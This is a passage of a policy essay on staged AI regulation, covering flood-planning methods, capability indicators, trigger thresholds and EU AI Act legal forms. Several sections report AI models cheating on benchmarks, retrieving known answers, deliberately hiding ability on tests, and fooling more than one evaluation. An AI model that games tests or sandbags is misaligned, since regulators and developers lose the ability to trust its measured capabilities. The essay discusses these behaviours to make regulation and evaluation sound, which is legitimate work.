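If progress is fast, a staged rule without preparation is nearly as bad as the dead end. The trigger for the government test comes in month 15, but the team is not ready until month 33. By then, models are already too advanced for the test.

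Early preparation removes the gaps between tests, but under fast progress even the government test stops working after 30 months. The legislature would need a fourth stage by then, and it should start looking for one now. Preparation may also waste money. Under slow progress, the government team would be ready in month 15 but wait until month 60 for its trigger. The legislature could reduce that cost by building the test network early and recruiting most of the team later, but this would lengthen the lead time.

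The options in the last two rows perform equally well, so the parties must choose between them on cost and side effects. If progress is slow, moving to the expert test as soon as possible adds 21 months of expert tests that the objective does not require, though someone who distrusts the basic test might still want them. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest keeping two to four preferred paths that reflect different points of view, so that the parties don't have to settle their disagreement until the paths separate. These two paths separate immediately, but both require the regulator to prepare the government test, so the parties can start that work while they argue about the rest.

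### RDM and DAPP on the same river

In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) used both methods to plan flood protection for the next hundred years on the Waas, a fictional river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta. In a computer model of the river, they varied the climate, the growth of towns, the strength of the dikes and the flood damage. The options included higher dikes, extra river channels, earlier evacuation and floating houses.

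The researchers began the RDM analysis by running 5,000 futures with no new measures. In 972 of them, flood damage passed €50 billion, which counted as a failure. One group of futures, which combined severe climate change with various kinds of urban growth, contained 91% of these failures, and 90% of the futures in that group failed. The researchers then tried several measures, looked for the remaining failures and improved the most promising measures.

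After three rounds, severe climate change still explained many of the failures, so they split the plan into stages. The government would first raise the dikes to withstand a 1-in-500 flood, then raise them again to withstand a 1-in-1,000 flood if the river showed signs of severe climate change. The signal was the number of days with unusually low water, averaged over 30 years. The staged plans further reduced costs, damage and deaths.

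For DAPP, an algorithm built sequences of up to three measures. A sequence moved to its next measure if a flood of a chosen size had happened in the previous five years. The algorithm searched for sequences whose costs, damage and deaths were low on average and varied little between futures. It kept 11 sequences that offered different trade-offs among these goals.

| | RDM | DAPP |
|---|---|---|
| Options examined | 14 policies | 1,000 sequences |
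| Model runs | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Result | One staged plan | 11 sequences and a map |
| Signal for the next step | Changes in river flow | A recent flood |
| Needed in advance | A few options and a definition of failure | All the options and the rules for ordering them |

When the researchers scored the RDM plan in the same way as the 11 sequences, no sequence beat it on every measure, so RDM had found a competitive plan with about a third of the computing. The additional runs let planners choose among sequences and see what each first step would lead to. For example, small or medium river channels would be enough for only a few years. Dikes built for a 1-in-500 flood, with an extra half metre of height, would last 50 to 75 years and still allow either stronger dikes or floating homes later.

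Kwakkel and colleagues consider the methods complementary because each provides what the other lacks. RDM identifies the conditions that cause a plan to fail, which helps planners choose signposts, but it offers little guidance on how to improve the plan. For example, they chose to improve the dikes after the second round, and analysts who chose the river channels instead might have ended up with a different plan. DAPP searches the options much more thoroughly, but somebody has to supply the signposts and triggers first. Planners can use RDM to find the signposts and then build paths around them, or build the paths first and then use RDM to look for futures in which they fail.

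This is a single comparison on a fictional river, by researchers who helped to develop DAPP. They tested only one version of DAPP, which needs a lot of computation, and they borrowed ideas from adaptive planning to make the RDM plan staged. The run counts are weak evidence of how much computation either method would need elsewhere.

The difference in signals is more useful to people writing AI rules. The DAPP sequences changed only after a flood, because the researchers had given the algorithm no earlier signal. A cyber law written that way would require a better test only after a serious attack. Using RDM, the researchers found a warning that did not depend on a flood, and a drafter could use RDM to look for a similar warning in AI.

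### Choices the methods leave open

Neither method settles which weaknesses to fix now and which to monitor, which is one of the hardest questions. Haasnoot and colleagues note that DAP gives no explicit guidance on this. Kwakkel and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Hamarat and colleagues that planners should deal with an uncertain factor from the start if it appears in every box of failures, but prepare a response and wait for a signal if it appears in only one. For example, models that hold back would spoil the cyber test at any speed of progress, so the law should guard against them from the first day. If a shortage of government testers causes failures only under fast progress, the law can expand the team later, as long as the expansion is quick enough.

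The number of stages depends on how fast the regulator can move from one to the next. More stages let the rule follow the risk more closely, but each needs its own trigger and preparation. If each trigger is *r* times the last, they are *d* × log₂*r* months apart. Under fast progress, the triggers at 4 and 32 are nine months apart, enough time for a change that takes three months. If the law had a stage for every doubling, the triggers would be three months apart, and the regulator would finish introducing one stage just as the next trigger arrived. With a lead time of 18 months, each trigger must be at least 64 times the last at that pace. For most AI requirements, two or three well-prepared stages are probably better than six that the regulator has not prepared for.

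Drafters also have to decide whether a rule can loosen as well as tighten. Most of the noise triggers in the Schiphol plan lead to more protection or stricter limits, and only one loosens a limit. The airport restricts flights if the number of people affected by noise rises by 5%, and allows more flights if population density in the noisy area falls by 2%. If an AI rule can only tighten, developers have good reason to oppose every change, because they expect it to be permanent.

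A relaxing step can be dangerous if the regulator loses the ability to tighten the rule again. Suppose the cyber law abolished the expert test after a quiet year, and the experts found other jobs. Replacing them would take six months, and under fast progress models would be four times as able by then. The relaxing step in the example avoids this problem because it exempts only particular models, so the experts keep working on the others.

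The last choice is how much of the later stages to write now. If the legislature lists the exact tasks for the government test, those tasks may be useless by the time the test begins. If it writes only "stricter testing", nobody can prepare, and developers will argue about what the phrase means when the trigger is met. Anthropic, for example, at first left the later levels of its safety policy undefined.

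A sensible compromise is to fix the trigger, the deadline, the people responsible and the minimum duty in advance, and leave the technical details to the regulator. The cyber law could require eight weeks of testing by a government team with full access to the model, and let the team choose the tasks. It should also set a fallback in case the details are not ready in time. For instance, the expert test could double from four weeks to eight until the government test begins. Developers would then have a reason to help the regulator finish, since delay would not leave them with the lighter test.

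## What to monitor and where to set the trigger

The cyber law set its triggers at half their tipping points because the regulator needed three months to respond and the score could double in that time. The same reasoning gives a trigger for any indicator that grows at a steady rate, as long as the indicator tracks the danger and people can read it early enough. Every indicator available for AI falls short of at least one of these conditions.

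| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | How people can game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic done to build a model | Before training, in the developer's plans | Shift work to stages the rule does not count | In a year or two, as methods improve |
| Capability tests | Success at chosen tasks | After training, before release | Hide ability, or train on the answers | In months, once models pass most tasks |
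| Task length | How long people need for tasks the model can do | Weeks after testers get the model | As for capability tests | When models outgrow the longest tasks |
| Incidents | Harm and near misses | Once harm has begun or nearly begun | Fail to report | Slowly, as reporting habits change |
| Users or revenue | How many people a fault could reach | After release | Split a product, or count users differently | Slowly |

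### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They choose the amount in advance, so a regulator can ask about a model before it exists. A large training run is also hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

But compute is only an input to capability. Kolt and colleagues report that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that substantial recent gains came from work after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule that counts only the main run misses both. Better methods also let developers build more capable models under a fixed threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues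 (2024) estimated that the compute language models need for a given performance halved every eight months. If that rate holds, then after two years a developer just under the threshold can build a model that would once have needed eight times the permitted compute.

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models different thresholds would cover:

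| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP, the level in the EU's AI Act | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in a US export framework that the government later withdrew | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The totals are 90% ranges, and the yearly figures are median forecasts. Kumar and Manning also expect the number of new models above the fixed thresholds to grow each year.

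The relative threshold would give a small team of examiners a steady workload. However, it measures a model's rank, and a model's dangerous abilities remain dangerous after other models overtake it. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP, so the rule covers models above 10²⁶. If a competitor then uses 10²⁸, the threshold rises to 10²⁷, and a model built with 5 × 10²⁶ is no longer covered, even though its abilities haven't changed. A relative threshold makes sense for deciding which models scarce government experts should examine first. A fixed threshold is better for safeguards against a particular ability, but mainly as a simple filter for deciding which models need a capability test.

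### Capability tests

A capability test measures something closer to the danger, and testers can run it before release. Its main weakness is its limited range, because a test gives little warning when every model scores near zero or near 100%.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have shown how quickly models can use up that range. The institute lets models attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised that network.

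Those runs had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with active defenders would be harder to break into. But the hardest range no longer distinguishes a very able attacker from an even better one. Testers could record cost as well as success, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and a later model's could be lower. They could also count the attack steps a model completes, which would show progress before the first full success.

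Broad risk levels have a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity. Eight weeks later, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical. A regulator who knew in July only that the best model was "High" could not tell whether the next level was weeks or years away.

Test makers also change their tests, and the scores change with them. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that in September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published three versions of its AI capability index in about a week. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, then 57, then 53, while GPT-6 Astra scored 61, 55 and 53. A law with its trigger at 60 would have covered both models under the first version and neither under the other two. The company had good reasons for the changes, which were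 to drop a test the best models had saturated and to raise the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% so that models could not memorise the answers. A staged rule should therefore specify the version of a test. When testers replace that version, they should run the old and new versions on the same models and convert the trigger to the new scale.

Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, or too low if it hides its ability. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a review in which the software company Cursor used another model to look for cheating in 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as coming from retrieving a known answer. Developers' incentives may change too. High scores are good advertising, but a law that places burdens on high-scoring models may give developers a reason to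 want lower ones.

A high general score may also be a poor measure of a particular danger, so a cyber law should use a cyber test as its signpost. Epoch AI, a research group, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch also tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

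### The length of tasks

METR measures models by their "time horizon". Testers give a model software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, estimate how long each would take a human expert, and fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and that the model may finish much faster. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no ceiling, so it can keep doubling as long as testers can find harder tasks.

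The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. METR (2026) compared its old and new sets in January:

| Period | 170 older tasks | 228 newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for the period since 2023, as of October 2026, is 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

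Readings for the newest models are much less certain than the trend. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored about 17 hours in April, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

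Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if testers discard those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. At a doubling time of 129 days, the lowest and highest are about 19 months of progress apart. A rule with such a trigger has to specify how to score cheating, or the developer and the regulator can each pick the figure they prefer.

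Smaller choices also affect the estimates. METR (2026) estimated in March that capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace.

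Such an error does no harm if the trigger and the dangerous level are both readings on the same test, because it affects both equally. It matters if officials define the danger in the outside world, for example as an attack that would take a skilled team a month, and then convert it into METR's hours, because real work is messier than the benchmark. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. At 129 days per doubling, AI would make up a fixed gap of that size in about two and a half years. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed conversion works.

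The small number of long tasks also makes the measure easier to game. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, notes that most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection with published descriptions, and that some lengths have very few tasks. It suggests raising a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. If a law relied on this measure, a developer could leave such contests out of training, which would lower the reading even if the model remained dangerous in other ways.

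Finally, the readings arrive late. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and does not test every release. According to Metavert, the latest update logged on METR's page in early October was from 8 May. If the trend had held, the best model's horizon would have more than doubled in those five months. A regulator therefore needs its own right to test models on a schedule, including those that companies use internally. Early in 2026, METR judged that the companies' internal models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours, while the best public model had a horizon of about 12.

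### Incidents, users and revenue

Incidents are more direct evidence of harm than the other indicators, but they come late. Xavier describes research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that treats media reports of AI incidents as a partial early warning. Coverage varies a lot by topic, and systematic data on how common and serious the harms are is still limited. A jump in reports may reflect more harm, or only more interest from journalists or a new law requiring companies to report incidents.

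The number of users helps with interpreting incidents. If a product's incidents and use both double, it may be no more dangerous per user, even though twice as many people are getting hurt. A regulator concerned with the danger of each use should divide incidents by use, while one concerned with total harm should use the total number of incidents. User numbers and revenue are also reasonable criteria for exempting small companies from expensive duties.

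User numbers are poor signposts for dangerous abilities, because a model can be dangerous before it has many users. For example, OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, to a restricted group of organisations. A company's spending on its own use of AI may be more informative. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher's daily use of AI agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. That could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research, though researchers might also be using the agents wastefully. OpenAI supports requiring AI companies to publish indicators of this kind. An outside auditor would have to check them, since the company controls both the numbers and the definitions.

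### Where to set the trigger

Suppose an indicator doubles every *d* months and reaches a dangerous level, *X*, at some future date. It stands at half of *X* one doubling time before that date, and at a quarter of *X* two doubling times before. In general, *L* months before the date it stands at

*X* × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

The lead time *L* is the number of months from when a model crosses the trigger until the stricter rule takes effect, including the weeks testers need to notice the crossing. The highest safe trigger is the level models reach *L* months before the stricter rule is needed.

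| Lead time | *d* = 7 months | *d* = 4 months | *d* = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4% | 1.6% |

Each entry is the trigger as a share of the dangerous level. The seven-month and four-month columns are close to METR's trends since 2019 and since 2023, respectively. Across the confidence interval for the more recent trend, a 12-month lead time requires a trigger between 9% and 20% of the dangerous level.

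Suppose the legislature assumes the indicator doubles every seven months and sets the trigger at 30% of the dangerous level, but the indicator actually doubles every four months. Going from 30% to 100% takes about 1.7 doublings, or about seven months. The response still takes 12 months, so the stricter rule arrives five months late, when the indicator is at almost two and a half times the dangerous level. The opposite mistake is milder. If the trigger assumes a doubling time of four months and the indicator actually doubles every seven, the legislature gets 21 months' warning, and the stricter rule starts nine months before it needs to.

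The drafter chooses the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger. The length of the warning is that number times the actual doubling time, so the warning shrinks if doubling speeds up after the trigger. This is a serious weakness if AI speeds up its own development, as METR thinks it already does at Anthropic. If the doubling time fell from four months to two just as a model crossed the trigger, 12 months' warning would become six. Drafters should set the trigger using the fastest doubling time they consider plausible during the response, even if it is faster than any in the past data.

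Capability also rises in steps as new models are released. According to Metavert, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026, 2.4 times as long. Suppose one model is just below a trigger of 12.5% and the next model's reading is 2.4 times as high. The first reading above the trigger is then about 30% of the dangerous level, which leaves seven months instead of 12. Testing models during training would help. Otherwise, the drafter can divide the trigger by the size of a typical step, which lowers it from 12.5% to about 5%.

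The resulting trigger may be unusable. If officials consider a horizon of 160 hours dangerous, which is about a month of full-time work, then with a 12-month lead time and a four-month doubling time the trigger is 20 hours. METR already calls its readings unreliable in that range, and Claude Mythos Preview may have passed 20 hours in April. The legislature then has to find a better test, start with the stricter rule, or shorten its response time. If it could respond in four months, the trigger would rise to 80 hours, although METR would need many more long tasks to measure a horizon that long.

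Success rates cannot keep doubling because they stop at 100%, so for them the formula should use the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, doubling about every 4.6 months. If 90% success were the dangerous level, the odds there would be 9, and 12 months earlier they would be about 1.5, a success rate of 60%. Two readings are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation shows why a trigger at 80% would probably be too late.

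### False alarms and missed signals

Lowering a trigger gives more warning but produces more false alarms. How low to set it depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. In the earlier comparison of rules, the strict rule lost 12 when progress was slow and the staged rule lost 4, so tightening the rule needlessly adds about 8 to the loss. A late trigger under fast progress adds 16. If *q* is the chance that progress really is fast, given the latest reading, tightening has the lower expected loss when 16*q* is greater than 8(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above one third.

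A regulator who follows this rule will sometimes tighten the requirement when the chance of fast progress is still below 50%. If the harm were permanent and a late trigger added 80, the regulator should act once that chance reaches 9%. People will see many of these decisions as mistakes afterwards, even though the policy was sound.

This calculation leaves out some of the harm false alarms do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. If companies and ministers stop believing the trigger, they may ignore it when it matters. The paper also notes that indicators need continuous funding and skilled staff, and that without them monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

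Waiting for a second reading prevents some false alarms but adds to the lead time. With a four-month doubling time, requiring confirmation three months later means lowering a trigger of 12.5% to about 7%, which will bring back some of those false alarms. Repeating the test immediately on the same model is better when the error is random, but it does not help when the error is systematic, as when a model hides its ability every time.

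The best evidence on choosing between triggers comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that guided policy in Austin, Texas, from May 2020. The city moved between stages of restrictions according to how many COVID patients hospitals admitted each day. The researchers used an epidemic model to find the trigger levels that would very probably keep intensive care within capacity while minimising time under strict measures. They compared these triggers with other sensible systems, including France's, which depended on how full intensive care was, and a widely used indicator for reopening schools and businesses. In their simulations, the alternatives either imposed more restrictions than necessary or tightened too late to prevent a disastrous surge.

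Intensive care beds fill up late in an outbreak because patients are usually very ill by the time they need one. Confirmed infections rise sooner, but the count depends on how many people get tested. Hospital admissions are a compromise between the two. For a cyber law, successful attacks are a late indicator, like full intensive care beds. Training compute changes early but is only loosely connected to attacks. Partial success on a hard cyber range may be the nearest equivalent to hospital admissions.

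The comparison has limits. The Austin results assume that the public complied. The researchers could estimate the delay between infection and admission from many earlier patients, but nobody has a similar record of the delay between a test result and real attacks. Austin could also relax its restrictions and reimpose them when admissions rose again, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

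Climate planners have to detect a slow trend in highly variable weather. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) developed an approach for the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water. They assess whether a signal is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to decision-makers, and suited to the institutions that have to act on it.

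Rare disasters are not timely signals of a change in risk. Suppose climate change makes a 1-in-100-year flood twice as likely. The chance of seeing no such flood in 30 years falls only from 74% to 55%, so 30 years without one is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Likewise, the absence of catastrophic AI incidents is weak evidence that their risk hasn't changed. Near misses and partial successes are more common, so a change in their frequency shows up sooner.

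The last two Dutch questions matter just as much for AI, where test results can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic has found with its own. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the dangerous threshold was, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. An agreed trigger may reduce that problem by giving everyone a definite level to act on, even though the true danger level is uncertain.

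Using more than one indicator can reduce missed dangers at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose a cyber range test and an incident count each miss 20% of real dangers and give a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger, and that their errors are independent. If either indicator is enough to trigger action, the rule misses 4% of dangers but gives false alarms 19% of the time. If both are required, false alarms fall to 1%, but the rule misses 36% of dangers.

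| Rule | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 20% | 10% |
| Act if either crosses its trigger | 4% | 19% |
| Act only if both cross | 36% | 1% |

Two capability tests would do worse than this, because a model that deceives one may deceive the other. A regulator can also use different rules for different responses. In the cyber law, either signal could be enough to start recruiting testers and building the test network, which costs little if the alarm is false. The eight-week government test delays every new model, so the legislature might require both signals for that. It would then have to lower both triggers or accept missing more than a third of real dangers.

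## How to write triggers and reviews into law

For an indicator and a trigger level to change what developers have to do, the law must also say who may change the requirement when a model crosses the trigger, how long they may take, and how a company can object. These choices affect the lead time. In the cyber law, the regulator can introduce a prepared test within three months, so the first trigger is a score of 4. If ministers needed another six months to approve the change, the lead time would be nine months. Under fast progress the score doubles three times in nine months, so the first trigger would have to be 1, which is the best model's score on the day the law takes effect.

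### Five legal forms

| Form | Who decides on the change | Time from trigger to change | How opponents can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting formula | Nobody, once the legislature has passed it | Days, or until the next date in the law | Dispute the measurement |
| Trigger confirmed by an official decision | An agency or a minister | Weeks or months, or forever if the law sets no deadline | Ask a court to annul the decision |
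| Delegated power to amend | An executive body, often subject to a veto by legislators | Several months to a year or more | Lobby for a veto, or go to court |
| Scheduled review | The legislature or agency that receives the report | A year or more, if the rule changes at all | Contest the report, or sue if it is late |
| Expiry date | The legislature, by renewing the rule or not | Until the date, whatever the evidence | Lobby for or against renewal |

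The times are rough and leave out the work of preparing the test itself.

The legislature can write a self-adjusting formula into law, so that the rule changes with a number without a new vote. Many countries raise their income tax brackets with inflation this way. The cyber law could require the expert test for every new model starting the month after any model scores 4. This would prevent anyone from stalling the change, but also from correcting an obvious error, such as a score that a model reached by cheating.

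An official who has to confirm the trigger can catch that error. But the official can also keep waiting for one more result, so the law needs a deadline for the decision and a default that applies if the deadline passes. Companies can challenge the decision in court. In the EU they generally have two months to do so, and the decision normally stays in force during the case. A separate procedure applies when an EU institution fails to make a decision it was required to make.

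A delegated power lets an executive body change part of a law without the legislature passing a new act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets out the Act's terms for this power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts a change after consulting experts. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either blocks the change, and either can revoke the power.

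The Commission may use such powers only for "non-essential elements" of a law. Under an EU version of the cyber law, it could probably move the trigger from 4 to 3. Creating an eight-week government test would be much harder to defend as non-essential, so the legislature should write that test into the law from the start.

A scheduled review requires someone to examine the rule by a set date, but usually not to change it. An expiry date forces a decision because the rule ends unless the legislature renews it. However, the date doesn't adjust to the pace of AI progress, and a divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse.

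The forms differ most in what happens if nobody acts, which is common. A formula tightens the requirement, an expiry date ends it, and the other three forms leave it unchanged. A drafter can change these defaults. For example, the Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### The trigger the EU rejected

The EU recently considered a trigger for some of the AI Act's main duties and decided against it. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

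Companies can show that they meet these duties by following harmonised technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

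The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) tried to solve this problem by making the duties' start date depend on when standards or other support became available. The duties would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was ready, or on a final date, whichever came first.

| | Stand-alone systems | AI in regulated products |
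|---|---|---|
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission argued that companies would otherwise face duties without standards, guidance or, in some countries, a functioning authority, and that this would raise their costs and slow innovation. It estimated that its whole package of amendments would save €297 million to €433 million.

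Most of the governments that commented on this point wanted fixed dates, for reasons given in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Germany agreed that standards were indispensable and supported the proposal's direction in principle, but thought a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for "adequate" support and a stronger role for member states in judging it, since their authorities would supervise most of the systems. Ireland and Estonia also stressed legal certainty. Denmark supported fixed dates but wanted the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk at least six months before the duties began. The Commission had already missed its February 2026 deadline for that guidance.

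Austria proposed keeping the original date and delaying only the penalties. Authorities could have advised companies and asked for corrections in the meantime. This option is useful for a staged rule because the regulator learns what goes wrong before it fines anyone.

Like most of the governments, the European Parliament chose fixed dates. Its committees backed them by 101 votes to 9, for predictability and legal certainty, according to Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional mechanism, and the final law contains only the dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

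### What the trigger would have changed

The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, because it saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But anyone can compare the trigger with the fixed date by varying when the support becomes ready. For stand-alone systems, the result is:

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Start under the proposed trigger | Start under the final law |
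|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 March 2027 | 2 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 June 2027 or later, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The trigger could only have made the duties apply earlier than the fixed date. With one standard finished by October 2026, the last row looked the most likely, although the Commission could have decided that guidelines were adequate support without the standards. The fixed date was the better choice for this requirement because Parliament and the Council gave up at most a few months of earlier protection, and companies knew the date more than 16 months in advance.

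It does not solve the original problem, though. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, either the duties will apply without them or the EU will have to postpone the duties again. The final law sets deadlines for some guidelines, but its recitals say only that the Commission should have the other support ready "in due time".

The earlier fixed dates also gave less certainty than they appeared to. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. Companies that had prepared for the August deadline had spent money earlier than necessary, and those that had ignored it lost nothing. Once legislators have moved a date, companies may reasonably expect them to move it again.

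The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though nearly everyone wanted a delay. An AI ability that doubles every four months would quadruple in that time, so amending a fixed rule may be too slow when AI progress speeds up. Legislators can also tighten a law while amending it. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the original proposal.

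Fixed dates are also partly the result of bargaining. Companies already selling systems that generate text, images or sound needed time to add machine-readable marks to the output. The Commission and the Council proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027, Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, and they settled on 2 December 2026.

The rejected trigger depended on whether regulators and standards bodies were ready, not on how capable AI systems were. Even if hiring software had begun to turn away many more qualified applicants, the duties would not have applied any sooner. Companies also help write European standards, so those that wanted a delay would have had a reason to let the work drag on, at least until the final date.

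For these reasons, the dispute is weak evidence about how the EU would treat a trigger based on a capability test. Germany's objections would still matter, because companies would not know the date in advance and would want to know how officials would decide that a model had reached the threshold. A test score with a published method would address the second objection much better than the word "adequate" does.

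### Systems already on the market

Every change to a requirement needs a rule for products already on the market. Under the version of the EU AI Act in the Official Journal, the high-risk duties apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt the whole model line until such a change. A company could sell one copy of a hiring program on 1 December 2027 and go on selling the same program for years without meeting those duties.

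The AI Act's bans still apply to older systems despite the exemption, and older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Spain wanted to extend that deadline to all older high-risk systems because it thought the exemption left them "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", but the final law did not include this change.

The exemption spares companies the expense of recertifying products that customers already rely on. Software changes often, so many old systems will probably lose the exemption. But a company that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid significant improvements, including ones that would make the software fairer or safer.

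A staged rule can create the same incentive at every stage. If the cyber law's expert test applied only to models released after the trigger, developers would hurry to release models just before it. The law could prevent this by giving developers of earlier models a deadline, perhaps 12 months, to pass the new test or withdraw the model. A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published, so for those models the test before release has to be right the first time.

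### Compute thresholds that officials can change

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of other evidence, such as its test results or number of users.

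The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act when better methods or hardware make it outdated, but the law does not specify how much better they have to be. This is an example of the gap Kolt and colleagues found in AI frameworks.

As methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But over a hundred models may exceed it by the end of 2028, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator can examine only a few. An automatic formula would have to favour one of these concerns, whereas officials can weigh both if they are required to make a decision.

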